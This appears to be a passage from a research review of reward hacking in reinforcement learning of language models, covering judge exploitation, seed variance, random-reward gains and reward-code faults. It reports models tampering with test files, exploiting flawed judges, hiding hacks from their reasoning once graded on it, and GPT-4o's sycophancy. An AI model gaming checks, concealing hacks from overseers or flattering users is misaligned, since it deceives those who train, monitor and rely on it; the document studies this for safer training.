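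Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of answer that contain no mathematical work but that some judges accept. They measured each judge's false positive rate on 471 problems and how often the policy wrote such answers in 4,000 responses, about 5% of what one training run generates. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote only 19 such answers on its own in 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded only about 0.03 of them per step.

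The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 examples, most of them its own correct answers. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages so that each pattern had each percentage once. This separated how often the policy wrote a pattern from how readily the judges accepted it.

The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs with seven judges. Four judges each graded six runs, one for every combination of three policy versions and two levels of problem difficulty. The other three judges graded nine runs in total, all on hard problems, and three control runs used a policy without planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues recorded all exposure scores before training. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind rose by at least 5 percentage points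 in two consecutive tests.

The policy exploited its judge in 12 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the judge's error rate on a pattern multiplied by how often the policy produces it. That pattern had the highest error rate in only six runs and was the most frequent in only two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

The error rate alone was much better at predicting which patterns the policy would exploit at all than which it would exploit first. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, it ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Exposure's main advantage was in predicting which pattern came first.

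The 12 successes are also less independent than they look, because the runs started from only three versions of the policy. Lyu and colleagues added six runs, each with its own starting policy and only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure gave a different prediction from either the error rate or the policy's frequency, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six. In four more runs, the software rejected one pattern by rule, as a developer might after finding a flaw. Exposure predicted correctly in three of these, and the error rate did in none.

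### From rewards per step to the time of onset

In one of the runs with two planted patterns, the policy wrote the first pattern in 2.13% of its responses and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems. With 256 responses per step, its exposure was

256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33

The policy wrote the second pattern in only 0.59% of responses, but the judge accepted it on 90% of problems, which gives an exposure of about 1.4. The judge's error rate alone therefore pointed to the wrong pattern.

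Lyu and colleagues had fitted a curve to the onset times in the main runs:

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 · log(exposure)

Here t is the training step at which exploitation begins. For the first pattern, which has an exposure of 3.33, the curve gives step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153, and the policy began to exploit it at step 60. For the second pattern the curve gives roughly step 205, and the policy never exploited it.

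Because the slope is close to −1, doubling the exposure roughly halves the time to onset. The starting rate implies that onset comes after about 280 rewarded responses. The actual count was usually higher, between 234 and 804 in the main runs, because a rewarded pattern becomes more common before it takes over. In all six runs with two planted patterns, onset came at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, so the curve gives only an approximate time.

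Exposure also predicts little about what happens after the first exploit. In three of these six runs, the other planted pattern later replaced the first. Once nearly every response follows one pattern, the policy can increase its reward only by switching to a pattern that the judge accepts even more often.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested whether rare patterns are harmless, using a 1-billion-parameter model that wrote short stories. Part of the reward depended on whether a story contained a particular word that the prompt never mentioned.

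| Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half of the stories contained it |
|---|---|
| 7.81% | 11 |
| 1.56% | 18 |
| 0.47% | 44 |
| 0.31% | 45 |
| 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

A word that was 25 times rarer took only about four times as long, so the time depended much less on frequency than the curve of Lyu and colleagues implies. With 128 responses per step, the rarest word appeared only about once every five steps, yet it still reached almost half of the stories. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off. Their learning rate was a hundred times lower, and their patterns replaced the answer, whereas a story can include an extra word and still do what the prompt asks. So a level of exposure that is safe in one set-up may be unsafe in another.

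### One judge, three seeds

In the main experiment, when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was the judge, the policy exploited it on hard problems with one seed but not with the other two. The doses in the fine-tuning data were also deliberately varied with each seed, so the difference between these runs was not pure chance.

The judge accepted one of the patterns on 37% of problems. With the seed that led to exploitation, this pattern made up 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples. If the policy then wrote it equally often, the pattern earned about 0.04 × 0.37 × 256 = 3.8 rewards per step. With the other two seeds, it made up 1.2% and 0.3% of the examples, which would give about 1.1 and 0.3 rewards per step. A reader who knew which seed each run used, but not how common the pattern was in its fine-tuning examples, would probably have attributed the exploitation to the seed alone.

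A second judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, is the first judge with extra training in checking answers. It was more accurate than the first on 1,000 ordinary responses from the policy (97.9% versus 93.3%), but the policy exploited it with all three seeds. An earlier study that Lyu and colleagues cite also found that a policy exploited the more accurate of these two judges but not the other.

The accuracy test used ordinary attempts at maths problems, which almost never contain the 14 patterns. The extra training made the judge better at grading such attempts but worse at rejecting the patterns. It accepted the pattern from the example above on 61% of problems, up from 37%, and another on 63%, up from 13%. A judge can be both accurate and resistant to the patterns. xVerify, the most accurate of the first four judges, accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited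 it.

### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

All 12 runs in which the policy exploited the judge used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, exploitation occurred on the hard set but not on the easy set.

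GRPO's normalisation gives an accepted response a larger advantage when acceptance is rare. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of responses to hard prompts and 61–67% of responses to easy ones. The advantage of an accepted response was therefore 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

A smaller advantage would only slow exploitation down. But the judge also rejects some answers that follow the pattern, and those have negative advantages. On average, the advantage of a pattern is proportional to

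(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

q is the share of all responses that the judge accepts. For a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, the average is about +1.0 when q is 20% and −0.06 when q is 64%. On the easy prompts, where q is 64%, an ordinary answer is slightly more likely than the pattern to earn the reward, so training discourages the pattern. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average by how often the policy produces the pattern. The resulting score separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did (99.3% compared with 97.4%).

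The formula also suggests how chance could decide a run's outcome. As the policy gets better at maths, q rises. A pattern with a 37% acceptance rate stops being reinforced once the judge accepts more than 37% of all responses. Of two runs that start with the same exposure, one may learn enough maths to pass that point before the pattern spreads, and the other may not. Lyu and colleagues did not test this directly. Their hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

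Prime Intellect found a different relationship with difficulty. In a writing task with several formal rules, the hidden word spread most slowly when the model could still improve gradually, taking 58 and 77 steps to reach half of the responses. It took 38 steps when the rules were almost impossible to satisfy together, and 47 to 51 when the model already satisfied them. Each setting has only one figure, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

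The reward probably explains why easy tasks did not prevent exploitation here. Prime Intellect added the score for the hidden word to the score for the task, so a response could earn both. When all responses did equally well on the task, their rewards differed only because of the word. In the maths runs, either a correct answer or an accepted pattern earned 1, so a policy that could already solve the problem had little to gain from the pattern.

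### How much chance changes the timing

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured the effect of chance more directly in *SimHack*. They trained Qwen3 models on programming problems, using software with a flaw in how it tested the solutions. Their dataset covers 325 runs of 33 recipes. For each of eight recipes, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model ten times, with the problems in the same order each time. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploited the flaw.

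Onset times varied substantially between runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues repeatedly split each set of ten runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' median onset times. The medians differed by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for one recipe. The average rises to 27% without a recipe whose difference was zero, probably because none of its runs reached onset before training ended. If onset times followed a bell curve, the standard deviation for single runs would be very roughly 40% of the median.

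This much variation makes it hard even to rank recipes. When the researchers ranked the eight recipes by the median of five runs, the ranking correlated only 0.67 with the ranking from the other five runs. They got a better ranking, with a correlation of 0.85, from a small simulator fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The simulator tracks how often each problem leads to correct, exploiting or other responses, and can repeat a simulated run a hundred times with almost no compute.

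In these experiments, a policy that exploited the weakness more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. This limits what exposure can predict, but it does not contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns competing within the same run. Policies trained with different recipes also differ in how quickly they learn and how often they find a correct solution.

Other results from Deng and colleagues fit the account based on exposure and difficulty. Increasing the number of responses per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 could make exploitation start earlier, as expected if the policy must sample an exploit before it can learn it. Exploitation also started earlier when training began with easy problems than it did under many other orders. They suggest that starting with easy problems leaves the hardest ones for late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit.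 Four orders chosen with the simulator's help delayed the onset of exploitation by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders.

Chance can also affect whether a run fails. In another study, Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten seeds collapsed against one judge.

### Cheating without planted habits

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models number puzzles written as small programming tasks. A model could earn the same reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files that defined and tested it. A separate exact check, not used in training, distinguished real solutions from tampering.

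Only two of the eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance levelled off when they did. The other six got better at the puzzles. Both models that cheated belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, but a third Qwen2.5 model did not cheat, so knowing a model's family would not have been enough to predict the result.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of them, although nobody had asked it to. Two models that had not learned to cheat before, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheated in 80–90% of their responses at the peak, and their true performance fell. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate also stayed close to zero.

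This is good evidence that the starting policy's habits matter, because the reward code stayed the same and only the fine-tuning data changed. In a further test with three smaller models, cheating examples made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples, and the smallest share led to the slowest rise in cheating. The paper reports no repeated seeds, and some of the six honest models might have cheated in another run or with more training.

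In other work, too, the tendency to cheat differs between model families. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding experiments in which Qwen models learned to exploit rewards very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. After fine-tuning on examples of cheating, the GPT-OSS family generalized the cheating to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 did.

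Sometimes a judge's flaw becomes visible only because one run among many behaves oddly. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes experiments with several models and reward mixtures. In one configuration, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on held-out factual questions jumped from about 5% to about 95% near step 400. The judge was GPT-4o, and only 6.7% of the answers it had marked correct contained the reference answer. The other configurations looked normal and would have given no reason to suspect the judge. But they used different models or rewards, so the case doesn't show that another seed would have avoided the problem.

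A long run in which the policy doesn't exploit a flaw doesn't prove that the flaw is harmless. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an environment in which researchers add known biases to a judge that scores answers against a list of criteria. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies exploited six of eight such biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A 300-step test could therefore have missed the bias that took longest to exploit.

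Agents can find flaws of this kind too. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tasks from Meta in a simulated smartphone. Its verifier compares an agent's actions with a reference solution and uses a judge model to check free text, such as the content of an email. When the researchers used the first version as a reward, an agent learned to write answers that the judge wrongly accepted. This happened on search tasks, where the verifier expects only one action, the final answer. The reward therefore depended on a single check, which probably made these tasks easier to exploit than those with several required actions. The researchers added a check on the style of the text, and the exploit stopped.

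On 450 hand-labelled attempts, the verifier agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. Those rates are excellent for scoring ordinary agents, but an error rate from a fixed sample can't show which errors an agent will find during training. The verifier also has two versions, so two runs reported as using Gaia2 may have used different ones without the reports mentioning it.

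### Two-peaked outcomes

Once a policy begins to exploit a flaw, the behaviour usually spreads fast. In Prime Intellect's runs, the share of responses containing the hidden word rose from almost zero to about half in roughly 20 steps. If training stops at a fixed step, most runs will therefore exploit the flaw either not at all or almost completely.

An average describes such results badly. Suppose clean runs score 80, exploited runs score 2, and half of all runs end up exploited. The mean is 41, but no run scores anywhere near 41. If c is the share of exploited runs and D the gap between the two typical scores, the standard deviation is

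D · √(c(1 − c)) = 78 × 0.5 = 39

ignoring the small variation within each group. "41 ± 39" would suggest a recipe with wildly variable scores, when in fact it has two quite predictable outcomes.

A small set of runs can also miss one of the outcomes. If half of all runs collapse, the probability that none of three runs collapses is 0.5³, or one in eight. A paper would then report three similar scores and a small standard deviation.

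| Share of runs that collapse | Chance that three runs are all clean | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 30% | 34% | 9 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 |

If none of three runs collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Ten runs without a collapse lower this limit to 26%. If five of ten runs collapse, the true rate could be anything from 19% to 81%.

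Testing a remedy is just as demanding. Suppose all three runs with the old judge collapse and none of the three with a repaired judge do. Even this perfect result misses the usual threshold for significance, because an exact test gives p = 0.10. With four runs per judge, p would be 0.03. To reliably detect a drop in the collapse rate from 50% to 10%, a team would need about 20 runs with each judge. The usual method for calculating how many seeds are needed to detect an average gain doesn't apply here, because it assumes that scores cluster around a mean.

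The collapse rate also depends on when training stops. In the worked example, the curve predicted onset at step 82. If we treat the curve's prediction errors as the spread between repeated runs, about 21% of runs would be exploited by step 60 and 78% by step 110. Two laboratories that stopped at these points would report very different collapse rates for the same recipe. Reporting the onset step of every exploited run and the length of every clean one is more informative. These data can be analyzed with the methods medical researchers use when some patients are still well at the end of a trial. Lyu and colleagues used one of these methods to confirm that patterns with higher exposure take off sooner.

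## Random rewards that raised test scores

A policy cannot exploit a reward that ignores its responses, but training with such a reward can still raise its test score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters, using rewards assigned by a simulated coin toss. After 300 steps of GRPO, its accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

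They tried five rewards, each time starting from an accuracy of 49.4%.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the answer key | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Matching a majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Putting anything in a LaTeX answer box | +13.8 |

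The reward for incorrect answers can still hint at the correct ones. Many wrong answers are close to the right one, and Zhu and Kang found that some answers in a "wrong" key of this kind are actually right. The coin-toss reward is a cleaner test because it can't contain such hints.

Shao and colleagues also varied the chance of a reward. At 70%, 30% and even 0.1%, accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, only about one of the 64 prompts in each step had any of its 16 responses rewarded. When the chance was zero, every advantage was zero and the model didn't change.

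Random rewards rarely helped models from other families. The two OLMo-2 models improved significantly only when rewards were based on correct answers, and Llama models mostly gained nothing or got worse.

### Why a coin toss should teach nothing

A coin toss is as likely to reward a wrong response as a right one. The advantage A is therefore independent of the response, and GRPO makes it average zero. Without clipping, the expected update is

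E[A · ∇log π] = E[A] · E[∇log π] = 0

It makes no difference if the model is usually right, because most of the rewarded responses and most of the penalised ones are then correct.

Even when the average update is zero, each update changes the weights, favouring whichever responses happened to be rewarded. A run's accuracy may therefore rise or fall by chance, but a consistent gain across runs needs another explanation. Researchers have proposed three: clipping, memorised test questions and the strength of the model.

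### Clipping

Shao and colleagues made eight updates on each batch of responses. After the first update, a token's ratio ρ can leave the band from 1 − c to 1 + c. Above the band, clipping cancels updates with positive advantages but lets negative ones through. Below it, the reverse happens. If μ is the average contribution of positive advantages, the expected update becomes

ρ < 1 − c: +μ · ∇ρ

1 − c < ρ < 1 + c: 0

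ρ > 1 + c: −μ · ∇ρ

Clipping thus pushes a token back towards the band, but the band affects common and rare tokens differently. With c = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.85 has a band from 0.68 to 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping can only push this token up. A token with a probability of 0.02 has a band from 0.016 to 0.024, so clipping pushes it down once it rises by more than 0.004. Common tokens can therefore keep chance gains that rare tokens tend to lose, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

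Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a useful habit. It wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code and had to make up the output. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to

0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%

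or about 10 of the 21.4 points. OLMo-2-7B never wrote code. A fine-tuned version of it wrote code 98.0% of the time, but was right less often with code (21.0%) than without (40.0%).

Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly by making the untrained Qwen model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding only the word "python" also improved the Qwen maths models, but it made Egashira and colleagues' models collapse on arithmetic.

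This is good evidence that the habit matters, but the evidence that clipping strengthens it is weaker. In Shao and colleagues' runs, random rewards produced consistent gains with clipping and no meaningful average gain without it. But some unclipped runs reached high scores by chance, and two of the three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth. The first version of their paper, *Spurious Rewards*, left the exact mechanism open, but the ICML 2026 abstract presents clipping as the explanation.

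In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with nearly the same settings and found the opposite. Accuracy could fall with clipping and often rose without it. They also tried tighter clipping limits of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. Some runs failed, and the successful ones reached about 70% accuracy whatever the limit. The model became more confident with clipping and less confident without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases.

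Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains. It applied to at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary random update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This difference in size doesn't rule out clipping, because random updates partly cancel. Over n updates, their total grows like √n, while a consistent push from clipping would grow like n. A push 17 times smaller could therefore catch up after about 17², or 290, updates, and the original runs made about 2,400. The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence that it isn't the sole cause.

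### Memorised test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether Qwen had seen benchmark questions during pretraining (contamination). They gave models the first 60% of each question. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer questions, Qwen completed none and answered 2.0% correctly.

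Contamination and clipping could combine to raise test scores. If the model has memorised an answer, it gives the tokens in that answer high probabilities, and clipping favours such tokens. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

To avoid contamination, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen on 700 of each. Accurate rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards brought at most small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these mostly disappeared on the 10-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined performance.

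Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500, but random rewards might have failed on their new problems because the problems were too hard rather than because they were new. The answers are long decimals such as 8586.00036544592, which the model almost never gets exactly right, so the accurate reward gave partial credit for close answers. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME are ambiguous in the same way. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 questions, but most of the benefit from uninformative rewards vanished on the 2025 questions, which were both newer and harder for the model.

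### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. Suppose n of G responses are correct. A perfect verifier gives the correct ones a total advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, of

n(G − n) / G

With 16 responses, this amount is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Rewarding by coin toss loses this much signal on average, so a model that is usually right loses less. But in both cases the loss is the entire signal, so the average left is zero. The formula is also symmetric, so a model with two correct responses loses as little as one with 14. The formula may explain why strong models have steadier training curves, but not why their accuracy rises.

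The experiments fit the proposal better than the formula does. A Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of unclipped training, before its gradients exploded. It also improved with clipping, unlike the ordinary Llama models that Shao and colleagues tested. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less than the 7B model. When Chen and colleagues trained models on hard AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated with little improvement, but the stronger QwQ-32B improved.

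The paper takes this as evidence that contamination isn't necessary. However, QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen, and the paper contradicts itself on the distilled Llama model. It describes the model's family as uncontaminated in one passage, but in another it reports that both the base model and the teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

### Fresh problems and one model at different stages

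To avoid memorised answers, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new school-style arithmetic problems for *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its development. At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Accurate rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by only 4.3. A slightly later copy had also been trained on 5 billion tokens of more selective data, in a stage called mid-training. It initially solved 13.5% of the problems, and random rewards raised its score by an average of 26.8 points.

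Memorised answers can't explain that gain, although the selective data may have contained similar problems. High starting accuracy can't explain it either. The gain is also an average of two very different outcomes. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have ended, on average, close to where they began. Across 12 copies from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the 26.8-point gain.

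In another experiment, Mao and colleagues gave both copies the same stored responses and the same random rewards, with 16 runs for each combination.

| Source of the responses | Average gain, end of pretraining | Average gain, early mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from end of pretraining | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Copy from early mid-training | +2.9 | +13.7 |

Within each row, the random rewards went to exactly the same correct and incorrect responses, so the difference must come from the model that learned from them. This is the clearest evidence that the base model matters beyond the quality of the responses it writes.

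Test scores could rise even when the training questions were meaningless. Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. A copy of the model from later in mid-training started at 20.5%, and the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Since the model had no problems to solve in training, it probably learned to use existing skills more reliably when it saw the instruction. The 68.5% overstates the typical effect because it comes from the best run, which can only be picked using the test answers.

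OLMo-3-7B, a newer model, also began to gain from random rewards during mid-training, but later than OLMo-2 did. SmolLM2-1.7B gained substantially from accurate rewards but little from random ones at every stage tested.

### Prompts and low starting scores

Some of the original gain may come from a low starting score. Shao and colleagues found that prompting the untrained Qwen model with a paragraph of Latin filler text raised its MATH-500 score from 49.4% to 68.8%. Training with random rewards had raised it to 70.8%. The 2-point difference is about one standard deviation of sampling noise on 500 questions.

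With the default prompt, the software could read an answer in only 78.9% of responses. If the unreadable responses had been correct as often as the others, fixing the format alone would have raised the score from 49.4% to 49.4 / 0.789 = 62.6%. That 13.2-point gain is close to the 13.8 points gained with the format reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a separate finding that the answer extraction method can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. But format can't explain all the differences in score, because another prompt made 93.1% of responses readable and scored only 61.6%, less than the filler text, which made 84.1% readable.

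Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most reported starting scores well below official or standardised results. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly. Wu and colleagues also found that much of Qwen's apparent gain disappeared when they tested the untrained model without its chat template.

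Different prompts could also explain why replications disagree, but it isn't clear which prompt the original experiment used. Chen and colleagues say it left out the usual instruction to put the answer in a box, while Shao and colleagues say they used Qwen's default prompt, which contains that instruction. Chen and colleagues also describe a replication by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement. That replication used different training problems, a limit of 1,024 tokens, a fifth of the learning rate and half the batch size, so the result can't be attributed to any one difference.

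### Random and format rewards as controls

The same algorithm with the same random reward led to opposite conclusions on Qwen and Llama. A higher score after training therefore doesn't show that the reward carried any information. Shao and colleagues recommend testing new methods on several model families and comparing the results with those from random and format rewards.

A random-reward control keeps the model, prompts and settings the same but replaces the verifier's verdicts with coin tosses. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding correct answers added 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points more than random rewards did. For OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining, the difference was 79.5 − 4.3 = 75.2 points on the arithmetic problems. Zhu and Kang also used a format-reward control, which shows how much a model gains from learning where to put its answer.

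These differences only roughly measure what a model learns from correct verdicts, because two rewards can raise the score in different ways. When rewarded for correct answers, Qwen wrote more code at first, as it did with random rewards, but later wrote less as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. Testing the untrained model with several prompts also helps, since it takes far less compute than a training run and would have revealed the 68.8%.

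One random-reward control run isn't enough, because it could easily miss the effect. Only half of the runs on the early mid-training copy of OLMo-2 gained much. Each of Shao and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, so three controls would take around 580 GPU-hours.

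## Faults in rollout, environment and reward code

Faults in the code can break a training run while its reward curve still looks healthy. A reward hack is a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task, such as code that recognises the tests and prints the expected output. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning, so the model could lose reward for what it wrote while thinking as well as for what it did.

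The figures compare the beginning of the affected run with its end. That run was small and didn't lead to a production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. They come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| Measure | Change from start to end |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
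| Features of solutions that are typical of hacks | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% fall probably came from the model using fewer telltale words per hack, or no longer writing about hacks that it considered and rejected. It doesn't measure the number of openly discussed hacks, which may have fallen much less. Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, and that hacks rose to 126, in line with the features of the solutions. Silent hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46, while open ones would have fallen by only 10%, from 89 to 80. For open hacks to fall by 61%, the total would have had to drop to about 54, which doesn't fit with solutions that looked more like hacks.

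To see why the penalty would have this effect, suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 40% of the time, while a hack always passes the tests but earns nothing if the grader detects it. If the grader receives the model's reasoning, it detects 90% of the hacks disclosed there and 30% of the others.

| Behaviour | Average reward if the grader receives the reasoning | Average reward if it receives only the solution |
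|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Announced hack | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Silent hack | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When the grader receives the reasoning and 11.2% of hacks are silent, the average hack earns 0.17, which is less than an honest attempt. The penalty therefore seems to work at first, but training will eventually favour silent hacks because they earn the most. If the reasoning is hidden from the grader, hacks are still rewarded, so the model doesn't become honest. But training no longer favours concealing the hacks, so a developer who reads the reasoning can still find them.

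Google also had a comparable run made after it removed the grader's access to the reasoning. Hack-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in wording. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because hack-like solutions can become more common in any run that rewards them. With one run of each kind, chance could also explain part of the difference.

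Models may differ in how easily they learn to leave things out of their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control the content of its reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet. A model with that ability could presumably avoid such a penalty by changing only its wording.

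### Other disclosures

Anthropic made a similar mistake in production models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error passed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other cases (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). A separate error exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

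*Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, lists further exposure of reasoning to grading, as well as a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour.

A reward function can receive the reasoning and give it no weight, so exposure alone doesn't show how much the behaviour changed. Redwood Research suspects that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models, but doesn't think accidental exposure is the main cause. Its proposed explanation is that a model sometimes thinks in its answer, which is meant to be graded, and may carry the habits it learns there into its reasoning. If so, correct reward code would reduce the problem but not remove it. The effects of a faulty run can also carry over to later models, because developers sometimes use one model's reasoning to start training the next.

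How hard the errors were to find depended mostly on how common they were. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received. If a fraction f of episodes is faulty, the probability that n random episodes include at least one faulty episode is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Faulty episodes | Chance of at least one among 100 | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
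| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

Redwood Research says the earlier Opus 4.6 error affected under 0.01% of samples, so someone reading random samples would almost certainly have missed it. Sampling from each environment separately works better when a fault affects a few environments, as the larger error did. Whoever reads the samples also has to know that reasoning isn't supposed to be there.

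Software can run a stricter test. Write R(x, z, y) for the reward of a response with prompt x, reasoning z and visible output y. If the reasoning is hidden from the grader, then

R(x, z, y) = R(x, z′, y)

for any replacement z′. Redwood Research proposes changing the reasoning in random episodes, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the reward moves. A judge model that gives varying scores needs several tries per version. The replacement should also contain something that a grader would punish, such as a stated plan to cheat, since swapping one harmless passage for another could leave the reward unchanged even with the fault present. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken a few person-hours, and building a process to catch such errors before training a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's guesses about Anthropic's systems, though even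 several times as much work would be little compared with training a frontier model.

Reward code can also change a model in unwanted ways even when it runs as written. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI reported the following month that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide the launch measured sycophancy.

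Adding a reward dilutes the others even if their weights don't change. If two rewards are uncorrelated and have equal variance, adding the second at half weight lowers the correlation between the total and the first from 1 to 0.89. Adding it at full weight lowers the correlation to 0.71. Each line of a description of the old reward would still be accurate, but the description would no longer match the reward the model was trained on.

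### Rollouts that change on the way to the trainer

Some faults damage the responses before the update without affecting the reward code. Masters and colleagues collected public reports of problems in training and evaluation software. In one report, rollouts came back as empty strings and training continued.

The effect on training depends on how many responses are empty. If all of them are, every reward is zero and the policy does not update. The program still counts steps, and the reward curve stays flat at zero.

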